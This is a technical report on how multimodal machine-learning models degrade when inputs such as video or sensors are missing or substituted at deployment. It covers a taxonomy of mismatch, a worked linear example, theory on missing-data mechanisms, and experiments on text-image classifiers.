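# Testing how trained models cope when their input modalities change at deployment

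## What modality mismatch is and what a test of it must specify

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that takes more than one type of input, such as sound and video. Developers usually train such a model on examples that include every input, but some of those inputs can be missing when the model is used. For example, a speech recogniser might learn to caption online meetings from the speaker's voice and a video of their lips. If the speaker turns the camera off, the model must work from sound alone.

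Chang, Braga and colleagues (2023), in *On Robustness to Missing Video for Audiovisual Speech Recognition*, built such recognisers at Google. Under loud background babble, one had a word error rate (wrong, missing and inserted words as a share of the words spoken) of 25.0 percent with the full video and 35.5 percent with none. Some of that rise is unavoidable, since lip movements carry information that noisy sound does not. But a reduced-input baseline, a comparable model trained from the start on only the remaining inputs, scored 33.5 percent, so a recogniser that had never learned from video would have done slightly better with the camera off.

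Modality mismatch is a difference between the types of input a model was trained on and those it receives in use. The cause can be as mild as a switched-off camera. *Deep Multimodal Learning with Missing Modality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 354 papers, lists other causes, including sensor failure, cost, privacy and lost data. One of its examples is NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity, whose inclinometer (a tilt sensor) failed after extreme temperature cycles, so engineers had to patch how its navigation software started up.

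### Modalities and how models combine them

The standard definition of a modality, given in *Foundations and Trends in Multimodal Machine Learning* (2022), is "a way in which a natural phenomenon is perceived or expressed". This covers the easy cases, but it doesn't settle whether a screenshot of a sentence is the same modality as the sentence in a text file. Parcalabescu, Trost and Frank (2021) point out in *What is Multimodality?* that a person reads both by eye, while a program needs quite different processing for pixels and for character codes. Under their task-dependent definition, two inputs belong to different modalities if they reach the learning system in different representations, or if no one-to-one mapping connects their basic units of information.

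In this report, a modality is a type of input with its own format and source, such as text, images, audio, lidar (distance measurement by laser), or a single lead of an electrocardiogram. We define it this way because format and source are mostly what can change in a model's inputs. A screenshot and a text file with the same content therefore count as two modalities, and swapping one for the other is a mismatch worth testing.

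Fusion is the step at which a model combines its modalities. In early fusion, the model joins them before most of its processing. For example, one version of the Google recogniser attaches each frame of sound to the matching frame of video. In late fusion, each modality goes through its own network, and the model combines the results near the end. In cross-attention, for each piece of one modality, the network computes how much weight to give each piece of another.

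A model's design determines how a missing modality affects it. The engine-fault classifier in *When More Modalities Hurt* (2026) encodes each of three modalities as 64 numbers and concatenates them into 192. It needs all 192 even when the truck's sensors report nothing, so the missing values must be filled in. In *On Robustness in Multimodal Learning*, McKinzie, Cheng and colleagues (2023) instead average the encodings of whatever modalities are present, so a missing one is left out. Nothing has to be filled in, but the absence can still do harm because the classifier was trained on averages over a different set of modalities.

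### Training modalities and evaluation modalities

McKinzie and colleagues write $M_T$ for the set of modalities in a task's training data and $M_E$ for the set available at evaluation. Each score $p(M_E; M_T)$ is specific to a pair of sets, and the relation between the two sets determines the type of mismatch.

| Relation | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $M_E = M_T$ | no mismatch | trained on sound and video, used with both |
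| $M_E \subset M_T$ | removal | trained on sound and video, used with sound |
| $M_E \supset M_T$ | addition | trained on sound, used with sound and video |
| $M_E \cap M_T = \emptyset$ | substitution | trained on text, used with speech |
| some shared, some not | partial overlap | trained on camera and lidar, used with camera and radar |

Partial overlap needs at least three modalities, which may be why it tends to go unnamed. With exactly three, there are 49 ways to pair a training set with an evaluation set, and 6 of them are partial overlaps. McKinzie and colleagues define only the subset, superset and disjoint cases. The closest named category is the "mixture" class in Tsai's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Generalizing Large Language Model Usability Across Resource-Constrained*, which groups dropped, added and reordered modalities together. When the new input serves the same function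 as the lost one, as radar does for lidar, the change is still a substitution, though only for part of the input. Disjoint sets do not guarantee that the new modality carries the old content, so the tester has to ensure that it does.

The terms "addition" and "substitution" are also ambiguous, because many models train in two stages. In the experiments of McKinzie and colleagues, the encoders first train on unlabelled data containing every modality, and $M_T$ describes only the labelled data for the task that follows. An "added" modality is therefore new to the task, but the encoders have already trained on it. Handling a modality that no part of the model has ever processed is much harder, and the notation does not distinguish the two cases.

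The definition of modality mismatch also does not cover loss within a modality. If a meeting participant walks out of shot for ten seconds, some frames are missing, but video is still in $M_E$. *Calibrating Multimodal Test-Time Adaptation under Reliability and Availability Modality Shifts* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates reliability shifts, where an input arrives in poor condition, from availability shifts, where it does not arrive. Removing all or part of a modality is an availability shift, while noise and blur are reliability shifts. Whether a model that copes with one kind also copes with the other has to be tested.

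### Two meanings of dropout, and missingness that training anticipated

The literature uses "modality dropout" for both a training technique and a failure at test time. In *ModDrop*, Neverova, Wolf and colleagues (2015) randomly dropped whole channels while training a gesture recogniser so that it would work with any number of them. The engine-fault classifier also uses this technique, blanking each modality with probability 0.2 during training and using all of them afterwards. *Dual-Stream Cross-Modal Representation Learning via Residual Semantic Decorrelation* (2025) instead uses the term for blanking a modality at test time, in a model that gets no retraining. To avoid confusing the remedy with the test of it, this report calls the technique *dropout training* and the event *removal* from here on.

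Many published "missing modality" scores do not measure mismatch, because inputs go missing in the same way in training and in testing. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MissMAC-Bench*, a benchmark for recognising emotion from speech, face and words, observe that most earlier methods simulate gaps with the same missing rates or masks in both phases. This is anticipated missingness, in which the inputs are incomplete but in a way the model was prepared for. A recent example is the flexible-modality evaluation in *FMA-Net* (2026), on detecting faked faces, where infrared or depth images are missing at a rate of 70 or 100 percent in both training and testing. The same label also covers tests that do measure mismatch. *MODAL* (2026), on re-identifying objects across cameras, discards modalities only at test time. *Robust Multimodal Learning via Cross-Modal Proxy Tokens* (2025) likewise reports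 results for models trained on complete data and tested with varying amounts of it missing.

*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) cites statistical advice to train on the gaps one expects when the goal is prediction. A clinic that knows many of its patients will lack a costly brain scan should follow this advice, but the resulting score measures only how the model handles gaps its developers foresaw. Lin and colleagues forbid such training in their benchmark because real gaps are unpredictable and simulated ones waste training data. The second reason looks weaker, because in one of the Google recognisers, dropping whole videos during training slightly lowered the error rate even when the full video was present.

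Training can also anticipate a change in inputs only partly. In *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?*, Salvador, Sequeira and Cardoso (2026) train on tables with 10 or 30 percent of values missing and test with up to 70 percent missing. Separately, they hold the rate fixed and change the reason values go missing. Both are mismatches, even though the model has seen missing values in training. Dropout training can fall short in the same way. Chang and colleagues note that even if each of 512 video frames is dropped with probability 0.9, a completely empty video appears only about once in $10^{24}$ training examples. A model trained this way has seen videos with missing frames but never one with every frame missing, as happens when a camera is off.

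Modality mismatch is a special case of distribution shift, which is any change between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, such as a new hospital, a new accent, or snow on the road. *ICYM2I* (Choi, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2025) treats a change in the pattern of missing modalities as a shift in its own right, and finds that the multimodal literature mostly assumes, implicitly, that this pattern stays the same.

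### What a test must state

A score under modality mismatch is hard to interpret unless the tester states which inputs change, how much of them changes, and in what pattern. The tester also needs to state what the model receives in their place, whether it also receives a signal that inputs are missing, and whether anyone may retrain or adapt the model.

Tests often specify *which inputs change* by covering every possible combination. *State-Anchored Complete-View Distillation for Robust Conversational Multimodal Emotion Recognition* (2026) tests all seven non-empty combinations of language, sound and vision. It includes the complete set because a method can gain robustness to missing inputs by getting worse when all of them are present. Full coverage is not always sensible. Chang and colleagues remove only video, because lip-reading without sound is still too weak for most uses of speech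 recognition.

A test should measure performance at several levels of removed or altered input. Plotting the results gives a degradation curve, which shows whether performance declines steadily or stays stable and then drops sharply. Two models with the same score at the highest level can have very different curves.

The horizontal axis needs a definition too. Lin and colleagues use two. Their missing rate is the share of all modality slots in the dataset that are empty,

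$$MR = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} k_i}{N \times U},$$

where $N$ is the number of samples, $U$ the number of modalities and $k_i$ the number missing from sample $i$. Since every sample keeps at least one modality, the rate cannot exceed two thirds when there are three, and the setting labelled 0.7 is really that ceiling. Their missing probability is instead the chance that each modality drops out of a given sample, rescaled to exclude samples with nothing left. With three modalities, a missing probability of 0.7 works out at a missing rate of about 0.54. "Seventy percent missing" can thus mean two noticeably different tests. An average can also conceal which modality bears the loss, and for that reason *MissBench* (2026) has one regime with a shared rate and another in which each modality has its own.

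*In what pattern* data go missing matters even when the amount is fixed. Losing every second frame of lip video does the recogniser little harm, because each word keeps some visual context, but losing the same number of frames in one block does much more. Statisticians also distinguish three kinds of missing data by cause, which Choi and colleagues illustrate with a self-driving car's lidar. If the sensor fails at random, its data are missing completely at random. If it fails in bad weather that the camera can also see, they are missing at random, which confusingly means that other observed data account for the gap. If it fails because of the temperature, which no other input records, they are missing not at random. Most tests delete inputs completely at random, so they don't simulate a lidar that fails in storms, when driving is hard.

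Tuning on the wrong missingness pattern can also lead developers to choose a less accurate method. In *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification* (2026), choosing a method on validation data with one pattern and testing it on another caused no measurable loss in balanced accuracy with 5 percent of the data missing, but a loss of 2.46 percentage points with 30 percent missing.

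The *fill value* is what the model receives in place of an absent modality. Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, write a single symbol, ⊥, for an absent modality and note that in practice it may be a masking token, a stream of zeros or a learned placeholder, each of which is a different input to the network. Wu and colleagues also describe random values, repeats of the last video frame, data from similar samples and the output of generative models. Some options are unavailable at deployment. For instance, copying the missing modality from another sample of the same class requires knowing the class, which the model is meant to predict.

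No fill value is neutral, because it "is still an input", as Kamalov puts it. Kamalov's study of dementia prognosis took patients with complete records and hid some of their test results from the model. A standard method for explaining predictions still assigned between 12 and 23 percent of the credit to the hidden tests, depending on how the model handled the gap. A poor score after a modality is removed may therefore reflect a badly chosen fill value as much as a fragile model, and distinguishing the two requires testing several fill values.

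*Whether the model receives a mask*, a signal indicating which inputs are present, matters most when the value used to fill in missing inputs could also be a real measurement. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) gives an example from hospital records. Only 40.5 percent of adults tested for COVID-19 at one healthcare provider had a record of vaccination, in a region where at least 75.7 percent had received a dose. A zero in the vaccination column could therefore mean that the patient was unvaccinated or that nobody recorded the vaccination. If the hospital adds a question to its intake form, the data change even though the patients are the same.

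Zhou and colleagues prove that when a mask marks which inputs are missing, and the gaps are random or depend only on fully observed inputs, the best prediction for a given input and mask stays the same when the missing rate changes. Without the mask, the best linear predictor from before the change can do arbitrarily worse after it than always predicting the average. However, a model trained only on complete inputs was never trained on a mask marked "absent", so it has not learned to use that signal when a modality is removed at test time.

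The last choice is *whether the model may change*. Lin and colleagues allow one set of weights, trained once and then frozen for every condition. Others allow changes after training. Sui and colleagues edit one layer, guided by a second model trained only on the remaining modality. *Test-Time Adaptation for Combating Missing Modalities in Egocentric Videos* (2024) lets the model adjust itself during testing, and so does the method of Li and colleagues, which keeps updating on a stream of unlabelled test data. Some samples in that stream are complete, and the method uses them to learn how to estimate what the incomplete ones lack. This setup reasonably represents a sensor that cuts in and out, but a sensor that has failed permanently yields no complete samples, so a score from the first situation is a poor guide to the second.

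## What theory says about lost inputs

A model that loses an input does worse for two reasons. The input held information, and training fitted the rest of the model to having it. A short identity separates the two. Let $A$ be the full set of modalities and $S$ the set that remains after removal, and write $e(M_E; M_T)$ for the error of a model trained on $M_T$ and evaluated on $M_E$. Then

$$\underbrace{e(S;A)-e(A;A)}_{\text{total drop}}=\underbrace{e(S;S)-e(A;A)}_{\text{information loss}}+\underbrace{e(S;A)-e(S;S)}_{\text{mismatch penalty}}$$

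The identity always holds because the error of the reduced-input baseline, $e(S;S)$, is added once and subtracted once. (For accuracy and other scores where higher is better, every subtraction is reversed.) Without video, the word error rate of Google's audiovisual speech recogniser rises by 10.5 points, of which 8.5 are information loss and 2.0 are mismatch penalty. Sui and colleagues call the total drop the "missing-modality gap" and the penalty the "unimodal robustness gap".

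### When the penalty can be negative

In an idealised setting it can't be. Once a fixed fill value replaces the lost modality, the full model's output depends only on the inputs in $S$, so it cannot beat the best possible predictor from $S$. For squared error, that best predictor is the conditional mean $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S]$. If the baseline attains it, the penalty is the average squared distance between the two models' predictions,

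$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X_S,\text{fill})-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_S])^2\big],$$

which is never below zero.

The penalty can be negative in practice because real baselines fall short of the best possible predictor. For example, training with lip video might improve a network's audio layers in a way that a small sound-only training run does not, and the full model would then outperform the baseline even with the camera off. The estimate can also fall below zero by chance if the test set is small, or because the metric differs from the quantity that training minimised. Finally, the full model may receive a mask that the baseline lacks, and the mask itself may be informative.

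The baseline does not affect the total drop, only how it is divided between information loss and the mismatch penalty. If developers tune the baseline much less carefully than the full model, its error will be too high, which overstates information loss and understates the penalty. The split therefore assumes that both models trained on the same examples (minus the lost modality), with comparable capacity and tuning. There can be good reasons to relax the first condition. For example, recorded speech is far more plentiful than speech with lip video, and a developer deciding what to deploy would want a sound-only model trained on all of it. But the gap between that model and the full model running without video would reflect a difference in training data as well as mismatch.

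### A worked linear example

Let $Y = X_1 + X_2$, where the two inputs are jointly normal with mean zero, variance one and correlation 0.8. A linear model trained on both learns a weight of 1 for each and makes no error. If $X_2$ is then set to zero, the model predicts $X_1$, so its error is $X_2$ and its mean squared error is 1.00.

The best predictor from $X_1$ alone does much better, because $X_1$ helps predict $X_2$. Given $X_1$, the expected value of $X_2$ is $0.8X_1$, so the best prediction is $1.8X_1$. The only error is the part of $X_2$ that $X_1$ can't predict, which has variance $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. The total drop of 1.00 is therefore 0.36 of information loss plus 0.64 of mismatch penalty, which arises because the full model still gives $X_1$ a weight of 1 instead of 1.8.

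For any correlation $\rho$ the split is

$$1 = (1-\rho^2) + \rho^2 .$$

As the inputs become more redundant, the information loss shrinks and the penalty grows by the same amount. At a correlation of 0.95, the baseline's error is only about 0.10, but the full model's error after an input is removed is still 1.00. Redundant sensors therefore do not necessarily make a system safe. They make it possible to build a model that copes with losing an input, but a model trained with both inputs always present gets no benefit from them here.

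Filling in a different constant would not help either. A constant $c$ gives an error of $1 + c^2$, which is smallest when $c$ is zero, the mean of $X_2$. If $X_2$ had a mean of 3 and the software still filled in zeros, the error would be 10.

The example also shows how sensitive the split is to the baseline. A poorly fitted baseline with a weight of 1.5 on $X_1$ instead of 1.8 would have an error of 0.45, and the tester would report a penalty of 0.55.

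With a correlation of −0.8, the split is the same, but the two inputs largely cancel, and $Y$ has a variance of only 0.4. An error of 1.00 is therefore two and a half times the error from always guessing zero. Zhou and colleagues use this kind of cancellation to prove that an unadjusted model can do arbitrarily worse than guessing the average. In their construction, the lost input has weight $b$ in $Y$, and the remaining input varies in the opposite direction and cancels its effect on $Y$. With $b = 3$, a weight of 1 on the other input and noise of variance one, $Y$ has a variance of 2, while the full model's error after removal is 10. The ratio of error to variance grows without limit as $b$ increases.

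### Training for the loss

Dropout training aims at the penalty directly. Suppose training sets $X_2$ to zero in a random half of the examples and supplies no mask. The linear model now has one pair of weights for two situations, and least squares finds a compromise. The weights $a$ on $X_1$ and $b$ on $X_2$ solve

$$a + 0.4\,b = 1.8, \qquad 0.4\,a + 0.5\,b = 0.9,$$

where 1.8 is the covariance of $X_1$ with $Y$, and the zeroing has halved the other covariances and the variance of $X_2$. The solution is $a \approx 1.588$ and $b \approx 0.529$. The error without $X_2$ falls from 1.00 to about 0.405, close to the floor of 0.36, but the error with both inputs rises from 0 to about 0.125. Zhou and colleagues show that random zeroing acts on linear regression like a charge on large squared weights, which is why the weight on the unreliable input shrinks.

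The total drop is now only 0.28, an apparent improvement of 0.72, but 0.125 of that comes from the model being worse to begin with. Publishing only the drops would hide this, so it is better to publish the errors too.

The half-and-half rate was a guess about how often $X_2$ would be missing. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, avoid such guesses by planning for the worst case. They train a linear classifier, with labels $y = \pm 1$ and weights $w$, against an imagined opponent who may set up to $K$ features of each example to zero. Their loss is the hinge loss $[1 - y\,w\cdot x]_+$, which is zero for examples classified correctly with room to spare and grows steadily otherwise. The opponent's best move is to delete the $K$ features that contribute most to the correct answer, meaning those with the largest $y\,w_j x_j$. If $s$ is the sum of those contributions, the worst-case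 loss is

$$[1 - y\,w\cdot x + s]_+ .$$

Minimising this over the training set, plus the usual penalty on large weights, is a quadratic program that standard software solves efficiently. The result bounds the training loss under any deletion of up to $K$ features, without assuming anything about how features go missing.

In the worked example, with squared error and only $X_2$ at risk, the same principle gives weights of 1.8 and 0.36. The penalty disappears, but the error with both inputs rises to 0.23, which is hard to justify if $X_2$ rarely fails.

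Globerson and Roweis tested the method on handwritten digits, with 50 training images per digit and up to 150 of the 784 pixels deleted at random. Its error rose more slowly than that of a standard linear support vector machine. However, they chose $K$ on held-out images with the same amount of deletion as the test images, so the method was tuned to the number of missing pixels, though not to which ones were missing. On spam from one author's mailbox, the method kept its advantage up to about 20 deleted words out of 185. Beyond that, both methods did no better than always guessing the more common class.

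The theory covers linear classifiers, and Globerson and Roweis left open how to extend it to the kernel methods that would make it nonlinear. It also lets the opponent delete different features from each example, whereas a dead sensor removes the same features from every example. Globerson and Roweis consider a version that matches the dead sensor. It is less pessimistic but harder to compute, and they could solve it only by listing every possible set of deleted features. Pixels have too many such sets to list, but three modalities can lose one or two in only six ways, so the obstacle largely disappears when whole modalities are at risk.

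### What a mask or a better fill value can do

The compromise in dropout training exists because a single weight on $X_1$ has to serve two situations. A mask removes the conflict, provided the model can use it to change that weight. With $M = 1$ when $X_2$ is absent, the predictor

$$\hat{Y} = X_1 + (1-M)\,X_2 + 0.8\,M X_1$$

has an error of 0 with both inputs and 0.36 without $X_2$, the best possible in each case. The product $M X_1$ is essential. A linear model that merely adds a term for $M$ can shift its predictions up or down when $X_2$ is absent, and since every variable here has mean zero, the best shift is none. Its errors stay at 0.125 and 0.405.

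Le Morvan, Prost and colleagues (2020), in *Linear predictor on linearly-generated data with missing values*, prove that if the outcome is linear in the complete inputs and the inputs are normal within each pattern of missing values, the best predictor is a separate linear model for each pattern. With $d$ inputs there are up to $2^d$ patterns and $2^{d-1}(d+2)$ parameters. Ten inputs therefore need up to 6,144 parameters, against 21 for a single linear model that adds a mask term for each input to indicate whether it is missing. Their error bounds favour the full set of models only when the number of training examples far exceeds $2^d/d$. As a compromise, they propose neural networks with one hidden layer that take the mask and the inputs, with missing values set to zero.

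There are again far fewer patterns to cover with modalities. Three modalities have seven non-empty patterns, and a separate model for each is just a reduced-input baseline kept for use when that pattern occurs. The drawback is having to train and store all the models.

The other remedy keeps the original model but changes the fill value for the missing $X_2$ to its conditional mean, $0.8X_1$. The model's weights of 1 and 1 then produce $1.8X_1$.

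| Model in the worked example | Error with both inputs | Error without $X_2$ | Mismatch penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on both, zero fill | 0 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| $X_2$ zeroed in half of training, no mask | 0.125 | 0.405 | 0.045 |
| Worst-case weights, no mask | 0.230 | 0.360 | 0 |
| Mask that can change the weight on $X_1$ | 0 | 0.360 | 0 |
| Trained on both, conditional-mean fill | 0 | 0.360 | 0 |

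The last row depends on the outcome being linear. *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues, 2021) shows that feeding conditional means to a model that is perfect on complete data is not optimal for most nonlinear functions. For example, suppose $Y = X_1^2 + X_2^2$, with the same correlation of 0.8. When $X_1 = 1$, the filled-in value is 0.8 and the model predicts $1 + 0.64 = 1.64$. The correct expectation is 2.00, because squaring the average leaves out the remaining variance of 0.36. The paper's bound on the extra error is large only when the function curves sharply in the missing direction and the observed inputs predict the missing one poorly.

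Retraining on the filled-in data can correct this, but without a mask, the best function has to jump at exactly the filled-in points. A complete record of (1, 0.8) should get 1.64, while an incomplete record filled in to (1, 0.8) should get 2.00. Functions with jumps generally take more data to learn, though the difficulty may be modest in practice. In simulations with 50 inputs, half of all entries deleted and 100,000 training examples, a network trained on exact conditional means came close to the best achievable score in every setting.

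The 2021 paper's main theorem shows that, for almost every smooth way of filling in missing values, a sufficiently flexible learner trained on the filled-in data approaches the best possible predictor as the data grow, whatever the reason values go missing. Filling in the missing values puts all records with the same missing pattern on a lower-dimensional surface. For almost all fill rules, these surfaces overlap so little that the learner can infer the pattern from the numbers alone. In the worked example, a real $X_2$ is almost never exactly zero, so the learner can treat an exact zero as a removed value. The trade-off in dropout training without a mask therefore comes from the linear model, and a flexible model could in principle avoid it.

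The theorem assumes continuous inputs and unlimited data, so it does not justify every fill value in practice. In a yes-or-no column, for example, a filled-in zero looks the same as a real one. More importantly, the theorem covers only missingness that was anticipated in training. It offers no guarantee for a model that trained only on complete inputs and then lost one, and in that case the choice of fill value can matter a great deal.

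Theory explains why accurate reconstruction is a poor target in itself. Salvador and colleagues compared ways of filling in missing tabular data and found only a weak rank correlation, about 0.16 to 0.32, between reconstruction error and prediction quality. Their method, which adjusts the filled-in values to suit the prediction task, beat the best classical one in 82 percent of cases when the missing rate rose from 30 percent in training to 70 percent in testing. When the rate rose only from 10 to 30 percent, it did so in just 25 percent of cases.

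### Why the input is missing

So far $X_2$ has vanished for reasons unrelated to its value. In Donald Rubin's 1976 classification, it is missing completely at random, meaning that $P(M \mid X, Y) = P(M)$, where $M$ is the pattern of gaps. When data are missing at random, the pattern may depend on observed values, and when they are missing not at random, it depends on the missing values. *Imputation for prediction* (2024) notes that researchers generally assume naturally occurring gaps are missing not at random, a condition under which most methods of filling them in are invalid.

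The fact that an input is missing can help predict the outcome. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) gives the example of an emergency department that predicts severe brain injury partly from whether a patient takes anticoagulants. A badly injured patient may be unable to answer, so severe injury is more likely when the answer is blank. A prediction for such a patient can defensibly use only the recorded values, $P(Y \mid X_{obs})$, or also use the fact that the answer is blank, $P(Y \mid X_{obs}, M)$. The two predictions can differ even when data are missing at random, because Rubin's condition allows missingness to depend on the outcome when the training data record it.

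The fact that an input is missing can itself help predict its value. In a variant of the worked example, the correlation is zero, so $X_1$ carries no information about $X_2$, and $X_2$ goes missing exactly when it is positive. A missing $X_2$ then has an expected value of about 0.80. A model that fills in this number has an error of 0.36 on the incomplete cases, compared with 1.00 with zero fill. Knowing only that $X_2$ is missing therefore reduces the error by about as much as a correlation of 0.8 did before.

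That gain lasts only while values go missing for the same reason. If the sensor fails at random at deployment, the missing values average zero again, and filling in 0.80 gives an error of 1.64, which is worse than ignoring the pattern.

*Robust prediction under missingness shifts* (Rockenschaub, Xian and colleagues, 2024) generalizes this. The best predictor for each pattern of missing inputs is guaranteed to stay the same from training to deployment only if, in both settings, what goes missing depends only on observed data. The theorem also assumes that the outcome does not influence what goes missing, which excludes the unconscious patient. The paper's example of a changing mechanism is magnetic resonance imaging. Doctors order the scan when they suspect something, so having one is informative, but it becomes less informative as scans get cheaper and more common. When the condition fails,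 no method tested in the paper recovers the best predictor. In the experiments, ignoring the pattern helped most when it had been highly informative in training, presumably because the shift did the most harm to models that relied on it.

Catoire and colleagues recommend that designers decide before development which of the two predictions to aim for, weighing the extra accuracy from using the pattern of missing inputs against the risk that the pattern changes. The prediction that uses the pattern is also easier to estimate. In their simulations with 1,000 training cases and up to 70 percent of one input missing, separate models for each pattern came close to the optimum for this prediction under all five missingness mechanisms they tried. Multiple imputation, which fills each gap with several plausible values and aims at the other prediction, did not estimate it accurately under two of the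 five. *Prediction with Incomplete Data under Agnostic Mask Distribution Shift* proposes a compromise that learns the predictors for all patterns jointly while suppressing correlations between the inputs and the mask.

*Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) describes decision trees that learn which values are reliably recorded for which cases and avoid relying on the others. If the data-collection rule behind that pattern changes, however, the tree may rely on values that are no longer recorded.

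### Removal as a distribution shift

Researchers classify distribution shifts by what changes. In covariate shift, how often each input occurs changes, but the relation between input and label stays the same. Removing inputs and marking the gaps with a mask is a covariate shift if the mask is treated as another input and the gaps are random or depend only on inputs that are always observed.

The usual remedy for covariate shift is to reweight the training examples by $p_{\text{test}}(x)/p_{\text{train}}(x)$, so that they resemble the data at deployment. This requires the two distributions to overlap. After a complete removal, every test input carries a mask marked "absent", which had zero probability in training, so every training example gets a weight of zero and none are left to train on. The training data also don't constrain the model's behaviour on masked inputs. A model that predicts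 $1.8X_1$ when $X_2$ is absent fits the complete data as well as one that predicts −50 whenever $X_2$ is absent. Making new examples by deleting $X_2$ from the complete ones does help. Dropout training does this some of the time, and the reduced-input baseline does it every time.

Silently filling missing inputs with zeros also changes the relation between input and label. In the original example's complete training data, the pair (1, 0) means that $X_2$ was zero, and the right answer is 1. After removal, the same pair means that $X_2$ is unknown, and the right answer is 1.8. This is no longer covariate shift. Zhou and colleagues point out that it isn't label shift either, the other standard case, in which label frequencies change but the inputs that go with each label do not.

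They also show how far unlabelled data from deployment can repair the damage. The missing rates themselves are beyond recovery in general. If a quarter of the entries in a column are ones and the rest zeros, it might be a complete record of something true a quarter of the time, or a record with half its values lost of something true half the time. But every non-zero entry is genuine. Comparing the share of non-zero entries before and after gives a relative missing rate for each input,

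$$r = 1 - \frac{P_{\text{test}}(\tilde{X} \neq 0)}{P_{\text{train}}(\tilde{X} \neq 0)},$$

where $\tilde{X}$ is the input as recorded. Zhou and colleagues prove that these rates, together with the labelled training data, determine the full distribution at deployment. For linear models the best weights follow from a formula:

$$\beta = \mathbb{E}[\tilde{X}_{\text{test}}^{\top}\tilde{X}_{\text{test}}]^{-1}\big((1-r)\odot\mathbb{E}[\tilde{X}_{\text{train}}^{\top}Y]\big),$$

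where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The published version has $r$ in place of $1-r$, which must be a slip, since it would set every weight to zero when nothing had changed. Applied to the worked example, with complete training data and half of the $X_2$ values silently zeroed at deployment, the corrected formula returns 1.588 and 0.529. These are the same weights as dropout training at the matching rate, and they bring the same trade-off.

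For nonlinear models, the method is to delete more values from the training data until its gaps match those at deployment. This works only if deployment has more gaps than training did. It fails when a hospital adds a vaccination question to its intake form, because the new records are more complete than the training data.

The proofs assume that each input goes missing independently, at a constant rate, and that nothing else about the population changes. An intermittent camera violates the independence assumption because all its pixels go missing together. The adjustment worked when Zhou and colleagues created the gaps themselves. On the "bank" dataset from the UCI repository, with simulated labels, the adjustment reduced a linear model's error from 48.0 to 44.2 percent of the label variance. A model trained on labelled deployment data had an error of 43.3 percent.

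The adjustment did harm on real records. Zhou and colleagues trained a linear model at one hospital to predict which intensive-care patients would die within 48 hours, then tested it at another. In one direction, the adjustment raised the mean squared error from 0.143 to 0.439. The chance that the model ranked a patient who died above one who survived also fell from 0.593 to 0.540, where 0.5 is guessing. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the two hospitals probably treat different populations, and that doctors choose tests based on the patient.

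## Experiments that remove or swap whole modalities

To split a drop in performance into information loss and mismatch penalty, we need three scores: the full model with all its inputs, the same model with some inputs removed, and a baseline trained and tested on only the remaining inputs. Sui and colleagues measured all three for 27 combinations of model and dataset. They trained the full models on pairs of text and image, then had them classify test examples with both inputs or with the text alone. The baseline had the same architecture but received an empty placeholder instead of the image in both training and testing.

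Every task was a yes-or-no classification. The task in Hateful Memes is to detect whether a meme is hateful, the task in SNLI-VE is to judge whether an image supports or contradicts a sentence, and IU-XRay pairs chest X-rays with radiology reports. The metric was F1, which penalizes both false alarms and missed cases and is reported here on a scale from 0 to 100.

The full model with both inputs beat the text-only baseline in 26 of the 27 settings and tied with it in the other. The full model did worse than the baseline in all 27 settings when it ran without the image.

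Removing the image lowered scores by 4.74 points on average. The individual scores imply that 1.43 of those points are information loss and 3.31 are mismatch penalty, so a text-only model of the same design would have avoided about 70 percent of the drop. But the total drop ranged from 0.08 to 20.29 points, the median mismatch penalty was only 1.38, and SNLI-VE alone accounts for more than two thirds of the summed penalty.

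SNLI-VE asks questions about an image, but the best text-only baselines reach an F1 of about 82, partly because the wording of the sentences reveals some answers. The image is therefore largely redundant. In the linear example, redundant inputs gave a small information loss and a large penalty. One of the SNLI-VE models, built on the image-text encoder CLIP, shows an extreme form of this pattern, with an information loss of 0.04 points and a penalty of 5.24.

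The penalty also appears on datasets without this flaw. On A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, the full model's accuracy was 50.8 percent with both inputs and 38.9 percent without the picture, while the text-only baseline reached 47.2 percent. Sui and colleagues also removed the text instead of the image from one type of model and found penalties of 1.7 to 4.3 points on the three main datasets.

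Models that mix their inputs more tended to lose more. The average drop was 7.4 points for models that used cross-attention, 4.6 for those that concatenated their encodings, and 2.2 for those that averaged the outputs of two separate encoders. But cross-attention had the largest drop of the three fusion designs in only three of six direct comparisons, and the smallest of all 27 drops also came from a cross-attention model.

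### Does a change in the weights explain the penalty?

Sui and colleagues looked for the cause inside the networks. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and some input directions affect the output much more than others. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, ranks these directions by strength. Let the columns of $V_{TI}$ be the $k$ strongest directions in a layer of the full model, and let $V_T$ hold those of the same layer in the text-only baseline. Each set spans a subspace, and the angles between the two subspaces are

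$$\theta_i = \arccos \sigma_i\big(V_{TI}^{\top} V_T\big),$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th singular value. If every angle is zero, the two layers respond most strongly to the same kinds of input. If every angle is 90 degrees, their strongest directions have nothing in common.

The average of these angles in the layers where text and image interact correlated with the total drop at 0.91, after rescaling within each family of models. In the cross-attention model that lost 20.29 points on SNLI-VE, the average angle was 16 degrees in one of the cross-attention layers and 2 degrees in the final classifier.

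Such a correlation could arise even if the rotation doesn't cause the harm. The total drop includes information loss, and a more informative image should reduce performance more when it is removed and change the weights more during training. The amount of training also differs between datasets. SNLI-VE has 353,482 training examples and Hateful Memes has 8,500, so even with fewer passes over the data, the SNLI-VE models could process about 17 times as many examples. The weights of the full model and its baseline can then diverge further, and SNLI-VE also had the largest drop for eight of the nine architectures. Finally, some strongly rotated layers do no harm. The layer that processes the image encoding rotated by up to 19 degrees, but nothing passes through it when the image is missing.

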